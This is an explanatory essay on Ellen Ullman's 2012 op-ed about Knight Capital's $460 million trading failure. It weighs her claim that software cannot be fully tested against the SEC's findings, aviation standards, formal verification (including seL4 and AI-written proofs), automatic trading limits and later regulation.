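# Ellen Ullman's op-ed on the 2012 Knight Capital trading failure and the limits of software testing

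## What went wrong at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Ellen Ullman is an American novelist and former software engineer, known for *Close to the Machine*, her 1997 memoir about working as a programmer. In August 2012 she published an op-ed in the New York Times, "Errant Code? It's Not Just a Bug", about a software failure that had just cost the trading firm Knight Capital nearly half a billion dollars. According to Doug Hill on The Society Pages, she argued that nobody can fully test a computer system.

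Knight, of Jersey City, New Jersey, was one of the largest market makers in the United States, meaning that it stood ready to buy shares from sellers and sell shares to buyers. It was best known for carrying out trades for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade, according to Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. Knight paid brokers for these small orders, which would once have gone to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). About a third of trading in NYSE-listed stocks took place elsewhere, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*. On 1 August 2012 the exchange launched the Retail Liquidity Program to win back some of the small orders. To let its customers use the program from the first day, Knight had to change its order router.

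An order router is a program that receives customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. Knight's router, SMARS, handled one percent or more of all trading in listed American shares. Often no single exchange has enough shares on offer to fill a customer's order, called the parent order, so a router splits it into smaller child orders. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, the router might send a child order for 300 to one exchange and another for 200 elsewhere, and carry on until the purchases add up to 1,000. This requires a running count of the shares bought.

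Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, blamed the failure on "a large bug" in a television interview, which Cendrowski (2012) reported two days later in *Why Knight won't be the only one*. A bug is a fault that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. The word is accurate but suggests a single mistake, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later traced a sequence of events that began nine years before the failure. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Because the case was settled, no court tested those findings.

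### The old code and the missed server

SMARS contained a function named Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where other parts of the router could still call it.

When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares as exchanges filled the child orders, and Power Peg stopped sending orders when the total reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it for another application, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move. This did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function.

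The new code for the NYSE program was supposed to replace Power Peg. Knight's programmers marked orders for the new code by reusing a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had formerly switched Power Peg on. This was safe as long as every server had the new code, but an order flagged "yes" would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

Knight began deploying the new code on 27 July. It proceeded cautiously, installing the code on a few live servers at a time over successive days. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

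### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's internal systems began sending automatic e-mails in response to customers' orders for pre-market trading. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that the failed deployment had caused the messages and that they gave Knight a chance to find the fault in time. That may be right, but anyone reading them would have had to know what Power Peg was and wonder why a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 was producing errors.

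At the open, the new code handled orders correctly on seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after exchanges had filled the parent order, because the counter that would have stopped it was no longer there. Another part of Knight's order-handling system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it had no connection to pass that information to the SMARS router.

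Power Peg processed 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, a net long position. In the other 74 it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and now had to buy them. Its own trading had moved the prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Most of the loss seems to have come from undoing the trades because, as Popper explained, Knight had pushed up the prices of many stocks and then had to sell them for less.

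People at Knight saw the positions growing almost at once. The unwanted trades collected in the firm's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million, but the positions it built up that morning came to more than three thousand times that amount. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to a control that would automatically stop orders once a preset threshold was passed.

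Knight relied on a person watching a monitoring screen, PMON, which showed positions only after the trades had happened. PMON raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. In heavy trading it also ran late and gave wrong figures. Senior staff saw a large volume building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly work out where these came from. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, but the router, SMARS, had none. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. It did have a cap on order prices, but the cap did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

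NYSE officials called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about the odd price swings, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to find which system was responsible, and the exchange called several times before deciding to cut the firm off. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an emergency. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

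During that search the team made things worse by removing the new code, the obvious suspect, from the seven servers that had it. On those servers, only the new code had kept the reused flag from starting Power Peg. Further parent orders now triggered the old function on all eight servers instead of one. The SEC gives no estimate of how much this added to the loss.

### The size of the loss

Many accounts of the failure give the loss as $440 million, the earlier figure, and others as more than $460 million. On 2 August Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million". It repeated the figure a week later in a quarterly filing, excerpted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems After August 1* (2012), and disclosed there that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it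 could stay in business. By then a group of investors had put in $400 million in return for preferred stock convertible into about 73 percent of the company.

The higher figure appeared in October 2012, when Knight Capital published third-quarter results showing $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees, a total of $461.1 million. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* presented the total as a replacement for the $440 million estimate. Most of the difference comes from a rise of more than $17 million in the trading loss itself, which Knight did not explain in its announcement. The SEC's "over $460 million" is close to the October total, although the SEC attributes all of it to the unwanted positions.

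### What people knew when Ullman wrote

The SEC published its findings on 16 October 2013, 14 months after the op-ed. In August 2012 the public had very little information. Joyce told Bloomberg Television on 2 August that the trouble was "an infrastructure problem", closer to networking than to trading strategy. Fortune guessed that Knight had bungled a software upgrade meant to get around the NYSE's new program.

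In mid-August, Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked To Dormant Software* cited two unnamed people who said that installing a new program had accidentally reactivated an old one, and that Knight's staff had looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened. This account was broadly correct but left out the missed server, the reused flag and the counter. In IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu*, Robert Charette noted that the report did not explain how the dormant software had been reactivated, and expected that readers would have to wait for the SEC to find out.

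### Allspaw's objection

Some engineers then took the SEC's order for a post-mortem, the report a technical team writes to explain a failure and prevent another. John Allspaw, who worked in web operations, thought this a serious mistake. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, published in Kitchen Soap two weeks after the order, he argued that a regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules require. That comparison produces a list of things Knight did not do: retest the code, have a second technician check the servers, and act on the e-mails. Such a list can be accurate without explaining why people acted as they did. Nobody at Knight meant to lose $460 million, so each person's actions presumably made sense at the time, given what they knew and what else they had to attend to. An explanation of the failure has to show why those actions made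 sense.

Allspaw also suspected that the size of the loss affects how people judge everything that led up to it. He asked whether readers would think Knight as careless if the same failure, with the same precautions, had cost $1,000. He made a similar point about the 97 e-mails, which seem damning to someone who knows the outcome, but engineers receive automatic messages all the time and learn to treat many of them as noise. Knight tried to fix the problem by going back to the last version known to work, which is a normal response to trouble after a deployment.

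A commenter on the essay, who signed as "JC", replied that hindsight was irrelevant because since 2010 the SEC had required limits at the point where orders leave a firm. Allspaw answered that the rule requires "appropriate" thresholds, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about what that means. His point about the rule is fair, but it is a weaker defense of Knight, which had already chosen a $2 million threshold for the 33 Account and had not connected it to anything.

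The objection applies to the SEC's claims about what would have prevented the failure, such as the claim that a simple double-check "could have identified" the missed server. A second technician might have caught the mistake, or might have trusted the first technician's work. The objection does not undermine the SEC's account of the mechanics, which Allspaw himself relied on for the flag, the counter and the eighth server.

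The SEC's order leaves much about the people involved unknown. The SEC mentions that another application needed the counter in 2005, but not why nobody thought of Power Peg when they moved it. Nor does it say whether the staff who got the e-mails had seen such messages before, or what evidence persuaded the team to remove the new code. In aviation, an investigative body separate from the regulator would put these questions to the people who did the work. Allspaw pointed out that electronic trading had no such body, only the SEC. The order contains no account from the technician of how the eighth server was missed.

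## Ullman's argument that no computer system can be fully tested

Ullman published her op-ed in the week after the loss, before Bloomberg News reported that Knight had accidentally reactivated an old program. Many people were saying that Knight should have tested its software more thoroughly. The SEC wanted firms to "fully test their computer systems before deploying coding changes" (op-ed, quoted in Engard, 2012, *One bug, millions of dollars lost*). Ullman replied that full testing was impossible. The account of her argument below relies on quotations in three commentaries, not the op-ed's full text.

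Ullman began by saying that a firm like Knight runs a collection of modules, separately made pieces of software that it has bought from several vendors and joined together. People tend to imagine instead one large program that a team of engineers knows intimately. The vendors keep their code secret, so the buyer can see what a module does but not how it does it. Each piece of hardware also contains programs that the buyer cannot inspect. Engineers call such a component a black box.

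The modules exchange data and requests in agreed ways, called interfaces, which Ullman described as "dimly explained". A vendor might document that a module accepts a price, for example, but not what it does with a price of zero. The programmer on one side, she wrote, "can only hope that the programmer on the other side has gotten it right". One of Engard's readers went further, saying that a firm would have to test its software alongside all the other software used in stock trading. The reader cited the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States, when automatic equipment responding to local conditions left 30 million people without power for 12 hours.

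Ullman's last point was that fixing one bug may introduce another. "There is always one more bug," she wrote in a passage quoted on The Society Pages. Repeated testing and fixing therefore can't produce a fully tested system, because each fix creates a slightly different system that nobody has tested yet.

She also wrote that "there is no such thing as a body of code without bugs", which annoyed another of Engard's readers, who wanted software to meet the standards people expect of bridges and planes. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since a ten-line program can easily be free of bugs. Her argument about testing doesn't depend on it, because even if a large program happened to have no bugs, no test could show this.

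Doug Hill, who wrote the commentary on The Society Pages, thought the op-ed supported a larger claim, that people are not in control of their technologies. He connected it with a scene in *Close to the Machine*, in which Ullman is designing a computer system for San Francisco agencies that help people with AIDS. The software is half finished when she meets its users. As they explain what they need, she takes notes while privately working out how to save the existing design. Testing would not have solved that problem either, because a test only compares what a program does with what somebody decided it should do. But Hill's claim doesn't follow from the op-ed, because people can control a machine they don't fully understand if they have a reliable way to switch it off.

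### The same idea in her earlier work

Ullman had been making versions of this argument for 15 years. In Salon's *Elegance and Entropy* (1997), an interview about *Close to the Machine*, she said programs accumulate changes and that after 10 or 15 years "no one person understands them".

The following year, in the first part of her Salon essay *The dumbing-down of programming*, she described finding hidden code in a PC in her own office. She had removed Windows to make room for Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. When she switched on the supposedly empty machine, it displayed the message "NO ROM BASIC". It was looking for an interpreter for the BASIC programming language, which was built into the earliest PCs but which she had not seen in one for some 16 years. She also learned that the machine's clock would jump back to 1980 at the end of 1999, and that the company that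 made its main circuit board had gone out of business. She wrote that people build computers the way they build cities, "over time, without a plan, on top of ruins".

The essay's second part, also in Salon, was about lost knowledge. Programmers come and go, and eventually nobody knows what problem the code was meant to solve or which solutions its authors rejected. Ullman's example was the American air-traffic control system, which IBM had advised the government to replace because nobody was left who understood how its host computer worked.

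In April 1999, Ullman published "The Myth of Order" in Wired, with a subtitle that compared software to a natural system that is "out of control". The article was about the Y2K problem, which arose because many programs stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. According to Philip and Harpold, in *‘Party Over, Oops, Out of Time’*, few of the programmers who wrote such code in the early 1980s imagined that it would still be running two decades later. They also describe a field of risk analysts whose view of testing was similar to Ullman's. These analysts held that exhaustive testing of complex, decentralized systems was difficult or impossible, and that some dangerous interactions appear only when all the parts are running together.

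Ullman's novel *The Bug* (2003) is about a bug that seems to strike at random. Programmers normally start by reproducing a bug, as Cass explained in a review for IEEE Spectrum, but they cannot reproduce this one. In *Warning. Warning. Warning. Fatal error. Stop* (Ullman, 2003), an extract from the novel, a novice tester brings the first report of the bug to the programmer responsible, who tells her without looking up to leave it on his desk.

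Ullman based the story on a bug she had struggled with for a year in the 1980s at Sybase, a database company. It eventually disappeared, and she thought she had fixed it. She told Gant in *The complete Metro/Ellen Ullman interview* that while writing the novel, she went back over what she had done and realized that it could not have fixed the bug. The bug may have remained until Sybase retired the product.

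She was more careful about testing in that interview than in the op-ed. She said there was code at every level from the chip to the network, and the layers could interact in so many ways that "for practical purposes" nobody could test every interaction. She also thought that programmers could get the bugs out if people only wanted computers to keep general ledgers, but people keep wanting computers to do more, which brings new bugs.

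### How quickly the combinations grow

Testing every possible case soon becomes impossible as a system grows. Suppose a system's behavior depends only on 30 settings, each either on or off. Every setting doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. A machine running 1,000 tests a second would get through them in about 12 days. With 60 settings, the same machine would take about 36 million years, and a thousand such machines would still take about 36,000. Real trading systems are even harder to test because prices and quantities can take many values, and the order and timing of events also matter.

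Testers therefore try a sample of the combinations, which works well for common faults. If one combination in a thousand fails, a million randomly chosen tests are practically certain to find a failure. But if only one of the 2^60 combinations fails, a million tests have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

A tester who runs a million random tests without a failure can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. But a firm that handles ten million orders a day could still have nearly 30 failures a day at that rate. The estimate also assumes that the test orders resemble real ones, and it does not show whether any particular untested combination works.

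A fault is harder to find when it requires a specific combination of more settings. If a fault appears whenever two particular settings are on, it affects a quarter of all combinations, so a few random tests will probably find it, even in a system with 60 settings.

### How well the argument fits Knight

Knight's failure on the morning of 1 August required only an order with the reused flag set to "yes" and a server that still had the old code. So the huge number of possible combinations does not explain why Knight missed the problem.

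Black boxes don't explain the failure either. The SEC order, which Pendleton (2013) quotes, describes Knight itself "developing and deploying new software code" for its router. Power Peg, the counter and the flag were all in the router's code, which Knight's programmers could read and change. The other cause was the missed server. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, called it a story that "starts and ends with human error".

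Ullman's point about interfaces fits the Knight failure better, although the flag was a small interface between parts of Knight's own system rather than with a vendor's. On seven servers a "yes" ran the new code, and on the eighth it ran Power Peg. The programmers who reused the flag relied on the code that read it to be correct, much as she described.

Ullman's warning about repairs fits best. Knight's team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code and made it worse. This repair let an old bug run on more machines rather than introducing a new one. Honeybadger, which sells error-monitoring software, pointed out in its newsletter that the team could have copied the new code to the eighth server instead. The 2005 change to the counter is closer to what Ullman meant, because it broke Power Peg.

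Ullman's 1998 essay describes Knight's situation more accurately than her op-ed does. She warned in the essay that programmers might become handlers of black boxes "that don't open or don't seem worth opening". Knight's programmers could have read Power Peg's code at any time, but had little reason to look at a function they no longer used.

Pendleton wondered why testing had not caught the fault. Ullman was right that no test can find every bug, but a test could still have found this one. In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma quoted the SEC's finding that Knight did not retest Power Peg after moving the counter. One test order at that point would probably have exposed the fault. If the order was for 1,000 shares, the tester would have seen Power Peg continue past 1,000 instead of stopping.

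Testing the new code in July 2012 might well have found nothing, because the code worked wherever Knight had installed it. Firms usually test a copy of a system, and the live system may not match the copy. This is a real limit on testing, but it differs from those in Ullman's argument. Finding the missed server required comparing the software on the eight machines, a simple check that doesn't involve an enormous number of combinations.

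Allspaw complained in Kitchen Soap that the right test is easy to name once one knows what went wrong. By 2005 Knight had not used Power Peg for two years, and testing it may have seemed a waste of time. Knight could also have deleted the function when it stopped using it. Deletion would have removed the need to test the function, and nobody would have had to guess which bug would turn up later.

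### The open-source reply

Engard agreed with Ullman that all software carries some risk, but disagreed that firms had to put up with black boxes. She argued that they could have "transparent tubes" instead if they built their systems from open-source software, whose code anyone can read. She cited the programmer Eric Raymond's saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look at a program, any given bug will be easy for one of them to find. She thought that these readers would find problems faster and fix them more efficiently, but did not expect them to find every bug.

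The Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to open-source projects, replied the day after the op-ed appeared. SFLC (2012) suggested that firms work together on an open infrastructure for high-volume algorithmic trading, which could reduce errors and possibly spare the firms expensive regulation.

Open code answers Ullman's complaint about black boxes, because a programmer can read the module on the other side of an interface instead of hoping that its author got it right. But publishing the code of a system with 60 settings doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

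People also miss things when they read code. Ullman admired Linux because it let engineers see the source, but she wrote in the same 1998 essay that a human reader can absorb only so much from thousands of lines of code. In college, Cass worked on a program that he had expected to write in a few days. Three weeks later he was still looking for a deep flaw in his logic, but the bug was a missing semicolon in a line he had read about a dozen times.

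Open code might have helped with part of Knight's problem. Knight's own programmers could already read the router's code, so any benefit would have had to come from outsiders, who might have asked why the router still contained a function that nobody had used since 2003, or objected to reusing its flag. One of Engard's readers suggested letting people outside the development team read the code and try early versions, which could have given Knight some of this benefit without publishing anything. But no one could have discovered the missed server by reading the code, because nothing in the new code was wrong.

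Another reader thought that open-source software would have fewer defects only if enough competent people had actually examined it. Few people seem likely to have studied one broker's order router in their spare time. Varma had argued for more than a decade that exchanges should use open-source software, and he repeated the argument in *Why exchanges should be forced to use open source software* after the BATS exchange announced that the program matching its buyers with sellers could, in certain cases, allow trades at worse prices than were available elsewhere. Every broker that trades on an exchange has a reason to care about a fault like that, so an exchange's code would probably attract more readers than Knight's.

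### Watcher programs

If testing cannot make a system safe, the alternative is to watch the system while it runs. Ullman took her model from credit cards, in a passage quoted in Advanced Trading's *After Knight Capital's Failed Gambit, Algo Trading Needs a Moat*. The law limits how much a cardholder must pay for a fraudulent charge, so the company that issued the card bears most of the cost and has a strong reason to catch fraud early. Card companies use artificial intelligence programs that learn where a customer usually shops, how much she spends and what kinds of seller she deals with. When a charge looks wrong, the company holds it and asks the customer whether it is valid. Ullman called the model "flawed" and acknowledged that these programs can be too sensitive and freeze a card on its owner's first trip to Paris.

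Ullman wanted every firm that traded by algorithm to have AI programs that recognized unusual patterns, and she wanted the SEC and other regulators to run their own independently. As a safeguard against trading programs like Knight's, these "watcher" programs would slow trading down and alert a person that something seemed strange, who would then decide what to do.

The remedy suits her diagnosis because a watcher monitors only the trades and needs no access to the inside of any black box. It could detect unusual trades, such as Knight's that morning, without identifying whether a vendor's bug, a missed server or a bad repair had caused them.

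The comparison with credit cards is less convincing about incentives. Card companies watch for fraud because they pay for it. Knight also stood to pay for its own trading errors, and the losses nearly destroyed it, yet it had no alarm on the router. This may be why Ullman also wanted regulators to have watchers. Alerts also work differently in the two cases, because a cardholder usually knows whether she bought something, whereas Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted positions came from.

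SFLC called AI market watchers "an expensive and possibly unworkable solution". Phil Albinus, who wrote the Advanced Trading piece, liked the idea and wondered why nobody had a system that could track every trade when American aviation and air-defense authorities could already track every aircraft in the sky. As an alternative, he suggested confining algorithmic trading to a single hour around noon, when everyone in the market would be watching, though he expected people to object that this would make prices more volatile.

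A watcher is itself a computer system, so by Ullman's argument nobody can fully test it. It might miss a disaster or stop trading for no good reason. It could still be worth having, because a loss like Knight's would then require the router and the watcher to fail at the same time. The amount of protection depends on how separate the two are. A watcher that took its figures from Knight's own monitoring screen, for example, would have been late and wrong whenever the screen was.

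## Two other answers: make the code correct, or limit the damage

Robert Dewar was more hopeful than Ullman about software. He was a computer scientist and co-founder of AdaCore, which sells programming tools to aircraft makers and others. He wrote about Knight's loss in August 2012 for Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, and CowboyRobot (2012) quoted the article on Slashdot in *Wall Street and the Mismanagement of Software*. Dewar argued that aviation had already shown that "safe, reliable real-time software" was possible, and that trading firms could have it too if they adopted similar methods and put safety first. He admitted that this would cost money, but "certainly" less than $440 million.

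The SEC asked for less than Dewar did. Its rules assume that software will sometimes fail, and they require brokers to limit the damage.

### What aviation demands

The main standard for software on airliners is DO-178, which sorts programs into five levels according to what a failure could do. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, the program is Level A, and its makers must meet 71 objectives. For 30 of these, someone who didn't do the work has to check it.

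Level A also has a testing rule that partly solves the problem of having too many combinations to test. Suppose a program acts only if 60 conditions are all true. Testing every combination would take 2^60 tests. DO-178 instead requires engineers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes only 61 tests: one with every condition true, and one for each condition with only that condition false. These tests will usually expose a condition that a programmer left out or got backwards. They can still miss a fault that depends on interactions between several parts of the program.

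DO-178's rules on unused code and software loading are more relevant to Knight. Makers have to remove code that serves no requirement. If they choose to keep code that is switched off, they must show that nothing can switch it on by accident. Power Peg would have broken both rules. The standard also requires a check that the right version of the software has been loaded onto the aircraft. Knight had no such check for its eighth server.

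All this takes time, and engineers must repeat much of the work whenever they change the code. Trading firms change their code often and in a hurry. The SEC approved the NYSE's new program on 3 July 2012, only four weeks before it opened.

Dewar's comparison with $440 million also makes his case look stronger than it is. Knight lost that sum once, but every trading firm would have to pay for better software every year. If a firm had a one percent chance each year of losing $440 million, its average loss would be $4.4 million a year, and it would be worth paying roughly that much to remove the risk. A firm that feared bankruptcy might reasonably pay more.

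One Slashdot reader found the comparison with avionics "almost offensive", because Knight's money had merely changed hands and nobody had died. The reader thought perfecting trading software would waste money and talent. The SEC's findings partly support this view, since Knight's unwanted trades gave some investors worse prices and others better ones.

Careful engineering also can't make up for bad requirements. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It did so, as its designers had specified, when sensors failed in 2018 and 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

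### What a proof can show

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a stated specification. It is appealing because testing has the weakness Ullman described. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

A simplified order router shows how a proof avoids this problem. Suppose a customer wants to buy P shares. The router starts a count, F, at zero and uses it to track the shares bought so far. While F is less than P, the router sends a child order for at most P − F shares, waits for the result, and adds the number bought to F. The specification is that the router never buys more than P shares.

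The proof has two steps:

1. At the start F is zero, so it is not more than P.
2. If F is not more than P before a child order, it can't be more than P afterwards, because the order was for at most P − F shares.

The count therefore never exceeds P. This holds for any order size and any sequence of partial purchases, so nobody has to test the cases separately.

In 2005, Knight did roughly the equivalent of removing the instruction that adds each purchase to F. Without that instruction, F stays at zero and the router keeps buying. The proof then fails because it relied on F equaling the number of shares bought. A proof checker would reject it without anyone having to guess that Power Peg needed a test. But Knight would have needed a proof for a function it had already abandoned, and would have had to recheck that proof routinely after changes elsewhere in the router.

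The proof also assumes that an exchange never sells the router more shares than the router ordered. Ullman's point about interfaces applies here too. A programmer who writes a proof has to state how the system on the other side of an interface should behave, but the proof can't guarantee that the system will behave that way.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built it, verified 7,500 lines of code with a proof of 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools, and the whole project took about 25.

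According to 2009 slides from NICTA, the institute where the group then worked, testing had found 16 bugs in the kernel. Verification found 160 in the code and about 150 in each of the design and the specification. These figures support Ullman's low opinion of testing, but they also show how easily experts can make mistakes in a specification.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about an operating system built on seL4, reports that verifying seL4 cost about $350 per line and calls this too expensive for most systems. Verifying a million-line trading platform at that rate would have cost $350 million, not much less than Knight lost. The true figure would probably have been higher, because the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size.

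Changes also took a lot of work. Donaldson notes that when the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, verifying the kernel again took around a person-year. He also quotes three computer scientists, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that verification would fail because real programs keep changing. Ullman made much the same complaint about testing and repairs.

AI has since made proving code correct much less work. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

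The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data to a library to find crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

A conventional program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models because the checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model has to try again. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

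So even if Ullman is right that nobody can fully test a system, people can now rule out a large class of bugs at reasonable cost. But Claude proved much less about each library than the seL4 team proved about its kernel. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does in every situation, whereas most of Claude's proofs show only that a program finishes without certain kinds of failure. Claude's proofs apply to single-threaded programs (those that do one thing at a time) in a model of one type of computer. OpenNET lists faulty hardware among the risks they leave out.

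A proof of this kind would have been useless to Knight. Power Peg ran for 45 minutes without crashing, sending orders that nobody wanted. Programmers call this a logic bug, and such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). To rule out Knight's bug, somebody would first have had to write down that the router must not buy more than the customer ordered.

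That rule is easy to state, but a real trading system needs many rules, and some seem obvious only after a disaster. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, argues that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. Testing can help here. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and a proof that it matched a formal description of Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the differences were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed those differences, because it compared the interpreter only with the description.

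A proof also could not have found the missed server. A proof applies to a particular program, and Knight's eighth server was running a different one, so a proof about the new code would have remained valid throughout the failure.

A list of assumptions might have helped, though. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, correct hardware and about 340 lines of unverified low-level code on one type of processor. The project's developers argue that a few explicit assumptions are much easier to check than thousands of lines of code. A similar list for Knight's router would have had to include "all eight servers run this version", and a technician could have checked that in minutes.

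### What the SEC asked for

Ullman described the SEC as wanting firms to "fully test" their systems. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, asked for less in her statement of 3 August 2012. She said brokers had to check that their trading systems were working properly, and told her staff to speed up a rule on the systems of exchanges and other market centers. "Fully" seems to be Ullman's paraphrase, or one she took from the news. The SEC was also cautious in its later order against Knight, which refers to preventing malfunctions "wherever possible" and responding promptly to the rest.

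Knight was already subject to the market access rule, 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and began to enforce in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and duplicate orders. Brokers must have these controls even if their software has no bugs, and a broker whose software has a serious bug could still comply.

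Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it ran a disaster drill over a weekend using test data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

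In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty under the market access rule. The fine was less than three percent of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the incentive to avoid such failures. The SEC also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, and that may have mattered more.

The rule Schapiro wanted became Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest off-exchange trading venues to maintain and test their systems and to report serious problems. It does not cover ordinary brokers, even though a broker's failure hastened its adoption. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest brokers but withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so the market access rule remains the main American protection against another failure like Knight's.

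European rules are more specific. Since 2018 the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms away from the live market, introduce them under preset limits, cap the size and value of orders, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU.

### How much a limit would have saved

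Knight built up long and short positions totaling $6.65 billion in 45 minutes that morning, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected the $2 million limit on its 33 Account to the router, trading would have stopped in about a second.

The table applies that average to other stopping times and assumes that Knight would have lost the same share of its positions, about seven percent, whenever it stopped.

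| When trading stops | Positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit (0.8 seconds) | $2 million | $140,000 |
| After 5 seconds | $12 million | $850,000 |
| After 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

This is a simplification. Knight probably built up its positions more slowly at first, when only one server was running Power Peg. The account also held positions from other sources, and exchanges might have filled some orders after the router stopped. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, Knight would have reached the limit in less than a minute and a half. The losses from an early stop would probably have been smaller than those in the table, because Knight would have had less time to push prices against itself.

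Ullman's watcher programs would have relied on a person to respond to an alert. Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but they spent the rest of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. With an automatic limit, people can look for the cause after trading has stopped.

Ullman also wanted her watchers to slow trading down, which is the more valuable part of her proposal. If a watcher had cut Knight's trading to a tenth of its speed, the positions after 45 minutes would have been $665 million instead of $6.65 billion. That would still have been a serious problem for Knight, but might not have threatened its survival.

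People can catch mistakes when the market moves slowly enough. In September 2004 a trader sent the NYSE floor an order to buy $10.8 billion of shares instead of $10.8 million. Traders there tried to confirm that the order was genuine, and it was soon canceled, with hardly any effect on the market.

### Citigroup's mistaken trade

A similar slip in London in May 2022 had a worse result. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistyped and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling it in portions. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges by the time the trader canceled the order, and it lost $48 million. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority published their findings two years later.

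The trader had received a pop-up alert containing 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss the alert without scrolling down to read the rest. The two regulators criticized this design, the slow response of the staff who monitored trades, and Citigroup's lack of a control that would have rejected the whole order. They fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

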